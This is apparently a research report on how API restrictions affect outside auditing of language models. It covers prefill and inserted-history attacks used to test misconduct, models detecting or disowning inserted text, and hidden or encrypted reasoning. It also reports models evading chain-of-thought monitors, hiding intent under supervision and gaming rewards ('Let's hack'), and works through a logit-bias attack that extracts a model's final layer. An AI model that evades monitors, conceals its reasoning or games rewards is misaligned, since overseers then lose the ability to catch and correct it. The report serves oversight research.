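The misconduct test inserts whole messages, so it still works on models that reject prefills, though a provider can make inserting messages harder by checking the encrypted reasoning in a conversation's history. The other uses of prefilling are harder to replace.

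| Research use | Full-turn insertion | Instructions in a prompt | Older Claude model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding refused topics | Possible but untested; the model can decline to extend the list | Nearly as good on Tulu 3; missed political censorship in DeepSeek-R1-70B | Gives the older model's topics | Works, for that model |
| Detecting training data | Poor fit; the model starts a new reply | Very poor when the document sits in a user message; explicit instructions untested | Unreliable on the Claude 4.5 models tested | Works well where the training data is known |
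| Text outside the assistant's character | Poor fit; the model answers as the assistant | Gets the assistant playing a part | Mostly fails with bare documents on Claude 4.5 | Works; the researcher can drop the chat format |
| Continuing misconduct | Works; this is the usual method | Can only describe the history to the model | Works, for that model | Works, for that model |

The 1.6% result probably understates how well prompts can work. Lau and colleagues define that condition as a user message containing only the excerpts and the document, with no request to continue it. A system prompt that told the model to write only the next word might do a lot better. But a wrong answer could then mean that the model had misunderstood the instruction.

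Full-turn insertion could partly replace prefilling in the crawler. The researcher would write a fake assistant message containing the first few forbidden topics, then ask for more in the next user message. Less reliable suggestions would be acceptable because the crawler checks each one with ordinary requests. But the researcher would lose the ability to make the model start the list, which seems to have mattered for DeepSeek-R1-70B.

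Older and open-weight models are good substitutes for studying language models in general, as in the experiment with empty reasoning, although even there the answer might differ on another model. They work poorly for questions about one product. Researchers can't learn much about what Claude refuses from a list of what Llama refuses, and they can't use an older Claude model to find out whether Anthropic trained a newer one on a benchmark published in between.

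Some commercial APIs still accept prefills. Lau and colleagues prefilled DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Wang and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash to continue half-finished sentences through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, although Rager and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Gemini and Grok did not allow prefills.

### Testing whether models notice

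All of these methods except the crawler's final check assume that the model treats the inserted text as its own. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption. They use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own.

Misconduct is a bad subject for such a test because a model may reject an inserted crime simply out of disapproval. The researchers therefore used trivial preferences. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 either/or questions such as "tea or coffee?", and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and restored a few. They asked each model every question in seven different wordings and kept only the questions where it made the same choice every time, which left 652 for Opus 4.5.

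They then inserted text that argued for one of the options, in one of three places:

- *Thinking tampering* starts the model's reasoning and breaks off in the middle of a sentence.
- *Direct-answer tampering* supplies about the first 25 words of the answer, also broken off.
- *Past-turn tampering* adds a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for a final choice.

In this report's terms, thinking tampering and direct-answer tampering are prefilling, and past-turn tampering is full-turn insertion. Customers can't write into the real reasoning of closed models, so for those models the researchers started the reply with a visible tag marking the text as thinking.

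The researchers measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether all of its earlier text was its own. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They measured resistance by whether the model's final choice went against the inserted text. In one example, Opus 4.5, which prefers indie games, receives an inserted opening that praises blockbusters. It finishes the praise and then adds that it would lean towards indie games. This counts as resistance even if the model later answers "me".

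A model that always answered "not me" would catch every insertion, so the researchers report balanced accuracy:

½ × [P("not me" | inserted text) + P("me" | the model's own text)]

When text arguing against its preference was inserted into its thinking, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% at detecting the tampering, compared with 50% for guessing. It never flagged its own text as inserted in the control condition, so this score means it detected roughly a third of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of them.

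The table gives Opus 4.5's results for text that argued against its preferences.

| Kind of tampering | Flagged when asked | Flagged, but followed | Not flagged, but resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Detection of tampering and resistance to it had almost no correlation across all models and conditions (0.08). With direct-answer tampering, Opus 4.5 often identified the text as foreign but had still gone along with it. With past-turn tampering, it rarely identified the text as foreign but often returned to its own preference.

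The detection rates are probably underestimates. When the researchers asked in the most effective way, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of thinking tampering. It did worse than in the main test when they asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning prefill attacks.

### What gives inserted text away

Style matters most for detection, at least in Claude models. When another model rewrote the inserted text but kept its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold. The rewriting had almost no effect on whether models resisted, but the odds of resisting were between 6.5 and 32 times higher, depending on the model, when the text argued against the model's preference than when it argued in favour.

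This suggests that the model resists mostly by returning to what it would have said anyway, whoever wrote the opening. The researchers found further support for this when they repeated the experiment with high-stakes content, using statements about seeking power and with simple moral judgements. Opus 4.5's resistance to tampering with its thinking rose from about 49% to 87%, but its detection accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing. When it objected, it treated the inserted text as a trick question or its own mistake, and almost never as someone else's writing.

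Claude detected some of the tampering because of how the researchers had to insert the text. In one variant, they let Opus 4.5 explain its answers. When it flagged tampering with its thinking, 97% of its explanations mentioned unusual formatting, mainly the visible thinking tag, which it rarely writes in reply to a casual question. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer, but the 67.6% figure may reflect the workaround for closed models as much as Claude's knowledge of its own writing.

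Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, introduced a less visible artefact. When the researchers reloaded saved conversations written by GPT-5.2, Inspect sometimes added a tag containing a coded message identifier to the end of the assistant's messages. The tag didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 cited the tag as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags lowered its attribution rate from 34% to 10% on chat logs but raised it from 43% to 51% on coding transcripts.

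Models also seem to take credit for code that works. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the code worked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember the whole thought process behind a fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written.

A researcher can reduce the stylistic problem with fairly little effort. When the writer of the inserted text first saw five examples of the tested model's normal answers, Opus 4.5's detection rates dropped from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. The researcher can also read the raw requests to catch hidden tags. Neither step makes the inserted argument one the model would have made, so resistance fell by less than detection did.

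### Whether refusing to continue shows good behaviour

After each model had written its next step in a misconduct transcript, Wang and colleagues also asked it whether it had produced the earlier messages or someone had inserted them. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

This could seriously distort the test. Suppose a model continues misconduct 30% of the time when it treats the history as its own, and never when it detects that the history was inserted. If it detects 88% of the insertions, it continues the misconduct in only 0.12 × 30% = 3.6% of the tests. The auditor would report that the model behaves well about 96% of the time, but in real situations it would behave well only 70% of the time.

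But the 88% figure has no control. Measuring how often Opus 4.5 wrongly disowns its own messages would require transcripts of it committing serious misconduct, which are hard to get. Its balanced accuracy would be 94% if it never disowned its own misconduct, but only 50% if it disowned 88% of that too. In the second case, its answers would show only that it tends to dissociate itself from misconduct.

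The closest available comparison suggests that dislike is the explanation. The researchers also made harmless versions of the same kind of agent task, for which each model could produce its own transcripts. Opus 4.5 scored 50% on these when asked a similarly worded question, and up to 73% when asked more detailed ones. A high rate of "not me" answers can be misleading. On coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

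How far prefilling can be trusted also depends on whether models act on insertions they can detect when asked. In a separate experiment with 14 models, the researchers replaced assistant messages in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted. The replacements may still have affected models that didn't mention them, but the hypothetical model above, which acts on every detection, is a worst case.

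A refusal to continue may therefore overstate a model's alignment, and nobody has measured by how much. The test measures roughly what it should if models stop mainly because of the content, as the high-stakes experiment suggests. But if they stop because they detect that the history is fake, a good score is weak evidence of what they would do after taking the first step themselves. Auditors who report a continuation rate should at least also report the answers to the authorship question and how often the model denies having done harmless work that it did do.

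### From 22 models to eight

Wang and colleagues started with 75 combinations of model and provider, from 14 developers. To pass their test, a combination had to continue all three half-finished sentences it was given without starting again or repeating the opening. Only 23 passed, which the paper's main text counts as 22 models.

They then dropped every model that had fewer than 327 questions with a consistent preference. With that many questions, a statistical test has a 95% chance of telling a true rate of 60% from one of 50%. Eight models remained: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.

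The eight models in the main experiment include no OpenAI models and no Claude models released since Anthropic withdrew prefilling, so API policy partly determined which models were tested. Detection was above chance in four of the eight, three of them Claude models. Newer Claude models are therefore the obvious ones to test next, but outsiders can't run the same experiment on them.

Researchers can still run the part that uses complete messages. In the experiment with replaced messages, Opus 4.6 was the best of the 14 models at detection, with an AUC of 0.80. But full-turn insertion was the kind of tampering that Opus 4.5 detected least often in the main experiment, at 9%. A low result on a new model would therefore not show that it also fails to detect prefills.

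To interpret a developer's audits, outsiders would need to know whether the model recognises prefills. Anthropic's auditor can still prefill Opus 4.6, but if the model recognises the inserted openings, its good behaviour after them is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure this prefill awareness before releasing a model. On models that reject prefills, only the developer and anyone it gives special access can measure awareness of partial-turn prefills.

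## Hidden reasoning and locked conversation histories

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called the chain of thought, is the closest thing an auditor has to a record of why the model made a decision. It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer let ordinary API customers read it. They send an encrypted copy instead, which the customer returns with the next request so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. In 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, also restricted changes to the conversation around that copy. This blocks a kind of experiment that researchers could run without reading the reasoning.

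### How the reasoning disappeared from view

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its model o1 at launch in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI explained that it might want to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. Monitoring only works if the model writes freely, so the company could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or to please users. But untrained reasoning might contain things that OpenAI did not want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It accepted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer and by showing users a summary.

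Anthropic was more open at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells Claude. The Claude 4 models returned summaries instead. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stopped returning reasoning in plain text and sent encrypted blocks instead, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026).

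| Form | What the customer can read | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | All of the reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now retired; open-weight reasoning models |
| Summary | A shorter version written by a model | Claude and OpenAI's hosted models, usually on request |
| Empty block | Nothing, except that the model reasoned | The default on Claude Opus 4.7 and newer Claude models |
| Encrypted copy | Nothing, but the model can use it later in the conversation | Sent with both summaries and empty blocks on Claude; sent by OpenAI when it isn't storing the conversation |

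OpenAI returns a summary of a model's reasoning only if the customer asks for one, and customers may have to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models. They pay for the hidden reasoning tokens whether or not they get a summary. OpenAI lets people read the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

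Anthropic's *Thinking* confirms that no display setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model summarises the reasoning, and the original model never sees the summary. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse, and that the main benefit of omitting the text altogether is faster replies. The API may also withhold parts of the reasoning for safety reasons and return an encrypted block with no readable text instead.

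The encrypted copy lets Anthropic give the model its original reasoning again on the next turn. Customers can't use it to substitute different reasoning, because the API ignores anything they write in an empty block's text field. For a similar reason, the prefill awareness study had to imitate the reasoning of closed models with a visible tag. Panfilov and colleagues also showed that the encryption at all three companies was imperfect.

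On some recent Claude models, the hidden material includes notes written for the person watching as well as private reasoning. Claude writes these short notes during long tasks with tools, describing what it has found and what it will do next. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 returns them in thinking blocks, whereas Opus 5 returned them as ordinary text. The blocks are empty by default, and a customer who turns the text on gets a summary of each note. Someone monitoring an agent can therefore no longer see the notes' exact wording.

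### Asking for the reasoning in the answer

A researcher who can't read the thinking blocks could ask the model to reason in its visible reply instead. Experiments on model behaviour often do this with a "scratchpad", a marked section where the model works through the problem before answering.

Several recent Claude models may refuse such a request, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the usual triggers, including a scratchpad that the model fills in before it answers, a "reasoning" field in structured output, and requests for the reasoning verbatim. For some other kinds of refusal, Anthropic recommends a different Claude model that may answer, but for this kind it advises customers to change the prompt instead.

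On 24 September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for these refusals when they come before any output. It says charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that the category produces few false positives. The charge will rarely matter to a research budget. The refusals could matter more, because if they affect some prompts in an experiment and not others, a comparison between the two groups would be misleading.

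Customers may still ask for a short explanation of an answer or for the evidence behind it. But an explanation the model writes afterwards is new text, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

### How preserved thinking works

Preserved thinking is Anthropic's check that a thinking block comes back with the same conversation that produced it. In a typical exchange:

1. Claude reasons and replies, and the API returns the encrypted reasoning along with the reply.
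2. The customer adds a new message and sends the whole conversation back, including the thinking block.
3. The API checks whether the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block are unchanged.
4. If they are, Claude sees its earlier reasoning and continues. If something has changed, the API rejects the request with an error that names the first block to fail.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a customer can add messages to the end of a conversation or change settings such as the maximum length of the reply, but correcting a single word in an earlier message invalidates every later thinking block, as does a change in the content of a linked image. Each thinking block also records the one before it, so the customer can remove thinking blocks from the start of the conversation but not from the middle.

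A customer can choose to have the API drop the affected reasoning instead of returning an error. The API then removes the first invalid block and all the thinking blocks after it, keeps the visible messages, and lists what it removed. This choice applies to one request at a time. In batch processing, which researchers often use to run many trials cheaply, dropping is the default. A researcher who edits a history and submits it in a batch will therefore get answers that look normal, even though the model no longer has its earlier reasoning.

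Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1, but only for API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. It said in its documentation at the time that the check would apply to all accounts on later models. Older accounts were still exempt on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but Anthropic applied the check to all accounts when it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The table is based on the company's support article, also called *Preserved thinking*.

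| Model | Checks new accounts | Checks accounts from before 31 August 2026 | Ties reasoning to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

The last column covers a separate rule. On four models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use the block. Accounts within the same parent organisation are linked automatically. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it and answers without returning an error. If one laboratory publishes a conversation in which Sonnet 5.5 did something alarming, and a second laboratory continues it from an unlinked account, the second laboratory would be testing the model without the reasoning that preceded the event, and might wrongly conclude that the behaviour was a fluke.

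Anthropic also limits which models can read each other's reasoning blocks. For example, Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read reasoning from Fable 5.2. Researchers therefore can't give Fable 5.2's reasoning to a smaller Claude model to see whether the smaller model would reach the same decision.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its support article, Anthropic says the check is meant to make distillation harder. Groups that copy its models without permission, often using thousands of fake accounts, commonly alter the earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but a user who edited the conversation could get Claude to reveal it. A model trained on that reasoning could gain capabilities its developer would not otherwise have achieved, without Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks, weapons development and other misuse.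 In its developer guide, Anthropic describes the purpose more generally as stopping people from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile, set.

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. It says the check adds to other measures, such as classifiers that detect distillation and the limits on moving reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards.

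The rule that ties reasoning to an account also has a privacy purpose. A thinking block is encrypted and can contain private information that the customer can't see, so someone might publish a transcript after finding nothing sensitive in the readable text. If only the original account can use the block, a stranger who finds the transcript can't use its hidden reasoning. The rule also makes it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones.

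These are good reasons to restrict a stranger's use of the blocks, but weaker reasons to stop a known researcher from editing a conversation in their own account. Anthropic acknowledges that editing has legitimate uses and offers technical substitutes for the common ones, but the substitutes serve people building products, and the article does not mention an exemption for research. It also gives no figures for how much distillation depended on edited histories, so outsiders can't judge how much distillation the check prevents. Distillers can still train on Claude's answers and summaries.

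### An experiment that needs the reasoning to stay fixed

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model lets personal connections affect its advice. The researcher's first message describes offers from two suppliers, mentions in passing that the manager's brother runs Supplier A, and asks the model to think the offers over and reply only "Ready". The second message asks which supplier to choose. Suppose the model picks Supplier A in 80% of runs, but in 30% when the researcher deletes the remark about the brother and reruns the whole conversation.

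The remark made a difference of 50 percentage points, which could have happened in two ways. The model may have considered the family connection in its reasoning and counted it in A's favour. Or the remark may have influenced the final choice without affecting the reasoning, so that someone monitoring the reasoning would see nothing wrong.

The researcher can separate these by deleting the remark but keeping the model's original reasoning. Let *a* be the rate in the original conversation, *b* the rate with the remark deleted and the reasoning kept, and *c* the rate after a fresh start. Then

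a − c = (a − b) + (b − c)

The first difference on the right, a − b, is the part of the effect that bypasses the earlier reasoning, and the second, b − c, is the part that works through it. If b is 70%, only 10 of the 50 points bypass the reasoning. If b is 35%, 45 points bypass it, and an auditor would learn very little from the reasoning about why the model chose Supplier A.

The researcher can do this without reading the reasoning, because the encrypted block keeps it fixed just as well as plain text would. The experiment was therefore still possible with encryption alone, but preserved thinking prevents it.

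| Request | Remark | Earlier reasoning | Picks A (invented) | With preserved thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | Present | Original | 80% | Works |
| Delete the remark, keep the reasoning | Absent | Original | 70% or 35% | Returns an error |
| Delete the remark, drop the reasoning | Absent | None | 40% | Works |
| Keep the remark, remove the reasoning | Present | None | 60% | Works |
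| Fresh start | Absent | New | 30% | Works |

If the researcher removes the remark and lets the API drop the reasoning, two things change at once, so a fall from 80% to 40% might come from losing the remark, losing the reasoning, or both. As a control, the researcher can remove only the reasoning from the original conversation. In this example the rate is then 60%, so the remark makes a difference of 20 points when the earlier reasoning is absent. The remark might matter more or less when the reasoning is present, and the 60% and 40% figures are compatible with either value of b.

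Auditors can still measure the total effect of the remark with a fresh start, which is enough for many audits. For instance, an auditor who only wants to know whether a model gives worse advice to people with foreign names can change the name and compare the answers. But a fresh start can't show whether the effect went through the reasoning, because the model reasons anew each time.

The researcher has several partial substitutes. One is to leave the remark in place and add a message saying that the brother has sold his company. This keeps the reasoning valid, but the model will still have read the original remark. The researcher can also paste a summary of the reasoning into a new conversation as ordinary text, though the model may treat the user's text differently from its own thoughts. On an open-weight model, the researcher can run the full experiment and read the reasoning.

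A research group with an older Anthropic account can still run the experiment on Opus 5.5, but a group that opened its account in September 2026 can't. Neither group can run it on Fable 5.2. Account age is an odd way to divide researchers, since it has nothing to do with the quality of their work.

The experiment has limits even where it works. Opus 5.5 and several other models always have thinking switched on, so they may reason again before naming a supplier, and the researcher can't hold that new reasoning fixed. The model might also notice that its earlier reasoning refers to a remark that is no longer in the conversation.

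The check mostly does not affect invented conversations. When a researcher writes the whole history, as in the tests that give a model a record of misconduct, there are no thinking blocks for the API to compare. However, real conversations with recent Claude models normally contain earlier reasoning, so a model might infer from its absence that someone made up the history. That would add to the doubts about those tests.

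### OpenAI's version of the check

OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2 and also calls it a safeguard against distillation. If a customer edits or inserts something before a piece of encrypted reasoning, the API removes that reasoning and answers without it. The same happens if the request carries a different end-user identifier. The API also removes reasoning when the customer moves to a less capable model, a different model family or another organisation.

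OpenAI's rule leaves more room for the supplier experiment. Its documentation states that deleting a whole item, without editing the others, does not by itself cause the API to remove the reasoning. A researcher could put the remark about the brother in a separate message, delete that message later, and keep the reasoning. On Claude, deleting an earlier message counts as a change. The two companies give the same reason for their checks, so the difference suggests that Anthropic could permit some controlled edits without giving up on preventing distillation. (It is also possible that Anthropic considered deletions and found them too risky.)

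### Summaries and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours option B. They then look at cases where the hint changes the model's answer and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. If the model follows the hint without mentioning it, the reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

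Researchers can't measure this properly from summaries alone. If a share m of the raw chains mention the hint, and the summariser keeps a share k of those mentions and never invents any, the hint will appear in a share m × k of the summaries. A result of 30% could come from a model that mentions the hint 30% of the time and a summariser that keeps every mention, or from a model that mentions it 90% of the time and a summariser that keeps a third of the mentions. Both cases give the same result, although the first model is mostly unfaithful on this test and the second is mostly faithful.

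If a summary describes a plan to deceive the user, the raw reasoning probably contained something like it. The lack of such a description is weaker evidence that there was no plan, because the summariser may have left the passage out or toned it down. Researchers can estimate how much reasoning is missing by comparing the number of billed tokens with the length of the summary, but they can't tell from this what the missing reasoning contained.

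Comparisons between models are risky for the same reason. If a provider changed its summariser but not the underlying model, a researcher who tested before and after would see the model's apparent honesty rise or fall. Outsiders also don't know whether a company instructs its summariser to leave out embarrassing or dangerous material. This is a reasonable concern because OpenAI said in 2024 that it hid the raw text partly to keep unaligned reasoning away from users, which is what a safety researcher most wants to find.

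### GPT-6 Astra and claims that outsiders can't check

Monitorability is related to faithfulness but easier to achieve. Reasoning is monitorable if someone who reads it can catch the model misbehaving, even if the reasoning doesn't fully account for the model's decisions. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI wrote that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Outside researchers who see only actions and outputs are therefore using the method OpenAI considers weaker.

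In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI measured how much incriminating information the model's reasoning contained when it misbehaved. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the system card, explains that OpenAI tested the model both in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it encouraged the model to evade the monitor.

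OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. However, it said it had seen no evidence of Astra concealing its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, which suggested that the risk might largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

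A related measure, controllability, is how well a model can shape its own chain of thought on request. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI had earlier welcomed low controllability because a model that can't shape its reasoning will struggle to leave out incriminating parts. Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra.

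OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that its product had become harder to monitor, so the finding is more believable than a favourable one would be. But outsiders can't confirm the size of the drop or the reassuring results, because both depend on the raw reasoning, which only OpenAI and any investigators it gives access to can read. A researcher could run a monitor on summaries from Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a lower score for Astra might come from the summariser. Applying OpenAI's methods to open-weight models would help to show whether the methods are sound, but it wouldn't confirm the figures for Astra.

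The cause of the drop is also uncertain. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing it out as text. Forkast links this design to the less readable reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would be hard to enforce if only a model's developer could measure its monitorability.

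### The pressure to look presentable

There is a serious safety argument for hiding reasoning from customers. If everyone could read it, embarrassing passages could lead to complaints and bad press, which would give the company a reason to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. OpenAI found that models often state bad intentions openly in their chains of thought, even writing "Let's hack", and that strong supervision applied directly to the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. Training a model to write presentable reasoning could therefore remove the warning signs without stopping the misbehaviour. Showing customers a summary helps because the company can make the summary polite without changing the underlying reasoning.

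OpenAI's record since then gives this argument limited support. The company had hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1, yet monitorability fell sharply with Astra. The decline might have been worse if customers had been able to read the reasoning. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

The argument is also about public display. A few auditors reading raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement would create much less pressure than millions of customers, and they could check whether the company had trained the reasoning to look good. A company can also train hidden reasoning this way, and outsiders who see only summaries would have little chance of noticing.

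The argument also doesn't justify locking conversation histories. In the supplier experiment, the reasoning stays encrypted throughout, so the company has no reason to make it presentable. The case for blocking that experiment rests on preventing distillation.

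## Token probabilities, sampling settings and thinking switches

Outsiders who can't read a model's reasoning can still study its answers statistically. They can send the same request many times and count the results, or use the API to get the probability the model gave each answer. OpenAI doesn't return those probabilities for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned them. Anthropic has also locked several settings that researchers relied on to keep repeated tests comparable. The usual argument for withholding probabilities is that they make a model easier to copy. The reasons for locking the settings are less clear, and Anthropic's release notes don't present the changes as safety measures.

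### Reading and changing the odds of a token

A token the model is certain to write has a log-probability of 0, a token with a probability of 50% has about −0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a million has about −13.8. A researcher who can see these values can ask a yes-or-no question once and learn that the model gave "yes" a probability of, say, 60%. Without them, the researcher would have to ask hundreds of times and count the answers to estimate that probability.

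Logit bias lets the customer change the scores before the software turns them into probabilities. If token i has the logit zᵢ and the customer adds a bias bᵢ, its probability at a temperature of 1 becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 2, the less likely one normally has a probability of 12%. Adding a bias of 2 to its logit makes the two equally likely. OpenAI's API accepted biases from −100 to 100, and developers use the feature to keep replies within a permitted set of words.

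A customer who can both bias tokens and see log-probabilities can learn more than the API shows by default. Adding a large bias to an unlikely token moves it into the list of most likely tokens, so the API shows its log-probability.

### How outsiders extracted part of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this combination to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20.

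Just before it picks a token, a language model holds a list of d numbers called its hidden state, h. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

z = W h

The vocabulary is much larger than d, the length of the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, whereas the open models that Carlini and colleagues give as examples have hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. In a toy model with five tokens and d = 2, the first two prompts might give lists of logits that look unrelated, but every later list would be a weighted sum of those two.

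The attacker collects the logits for many different prompts and arranges them as the columns of a matrix. The rank of that matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others. It rises with each new prompt until it reaches d. Real outputs contain rounding errors, so the attacker looks for the point where the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, drop sharply to near zero. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known d of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

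APIs return a few log-probabilities instead of full lists of logits, so the attacker has to reconstruct the lists. Suppose R is the likeliest token, and the attacker adds a bias B to token i. If y_R and yᵢ are the two log-probabilities that come back, then

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

With five log-probabilities per reply, each request reveals the logits of four tokens relative to R. To find d, the attacker needs these relative logits for only slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary, on each of slightly more than d prompts. If d is 2,048, that takes roughly 2,048 × 2,048 ÷ 4 requests, or about a million.

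| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Found, but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) | Found, but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment, confirmed the dimensions, and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures. The recovered weight matrix W matched the real one up to an unknown linear transformation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer. However, a model's width hints at its total size, which companies had been keeping secret.

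OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues say only that the changes are similar to the defences they recommend, which include removing logit bias and refusing requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. Blocking the combination makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't stop it. An attacker with logit bias alone can raise a token's score until the model picks it, then work out the logit from the bias needed. Another proposed defence would let customers keep both features. It adds fake dimensions to the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

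The extraction result is therefore a good reason to restrict the combination of features, but a weak reason to withhold log-probabilities altogether. Distillation is a better reason to withhold them. If a model gives one word a 60% probability and another 40%, someone copying it needs many samples to estimate that split, but log-probabilities reveal it in one request. Unfortunately, researchers want log-probabilities for the same reason.

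According to the essay that O'Reilly reprinted, Google returns log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned them for any model. The essay doesn't cover GPT-6. OpenAI's API reference still describes the log-probability option, so a researcher has to check each model separately. Anyone running an open-weight model can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

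### The cost of finding rare behaviour

Suppose a model responds to a certain request with a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n attempts is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, that number has to fall to 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million

At 200 tokens per reply, 3 million replies contain 600 million tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so the test would cost about $12,000, not counting the input or the model's reasoning. A person, or more likely another model, would also have to check every reply. A single sighting is not enough to estimate the true rate with much precision. For a relative standard error of 10%, the researcher would need about 100 sightings, or about 100 million replies, at a cost of $400,000.

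These calculations are for one request, but an audit makes many. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says its automated audit used about 100,000 queries and was "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". If every query had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular failure, an audit of that size would catch it less than 10% of the time.

Scoring avoids the sampling. The researcher writes out the dangerous reply and has the model process it in one pass, which gives the probability of each token after the ones before it. If a five-token reply has token probabilities of 0.001, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, then

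log P = −6.91 − 1.61 − 0.69 − 2.30 − 2.30 = −13.81

This is a probability of one in a million, which the researcher has measured in one pass. Seeing such an output once would take about 3 million samples.

The result is only a lower bound on the behaviour, because it covers one wording. If B is the set of all replies that count as dangerous and y* is the one the researcher wrote, then

P(dangerous reply) = Σ P(y) over all y in B ≥ P(y*)

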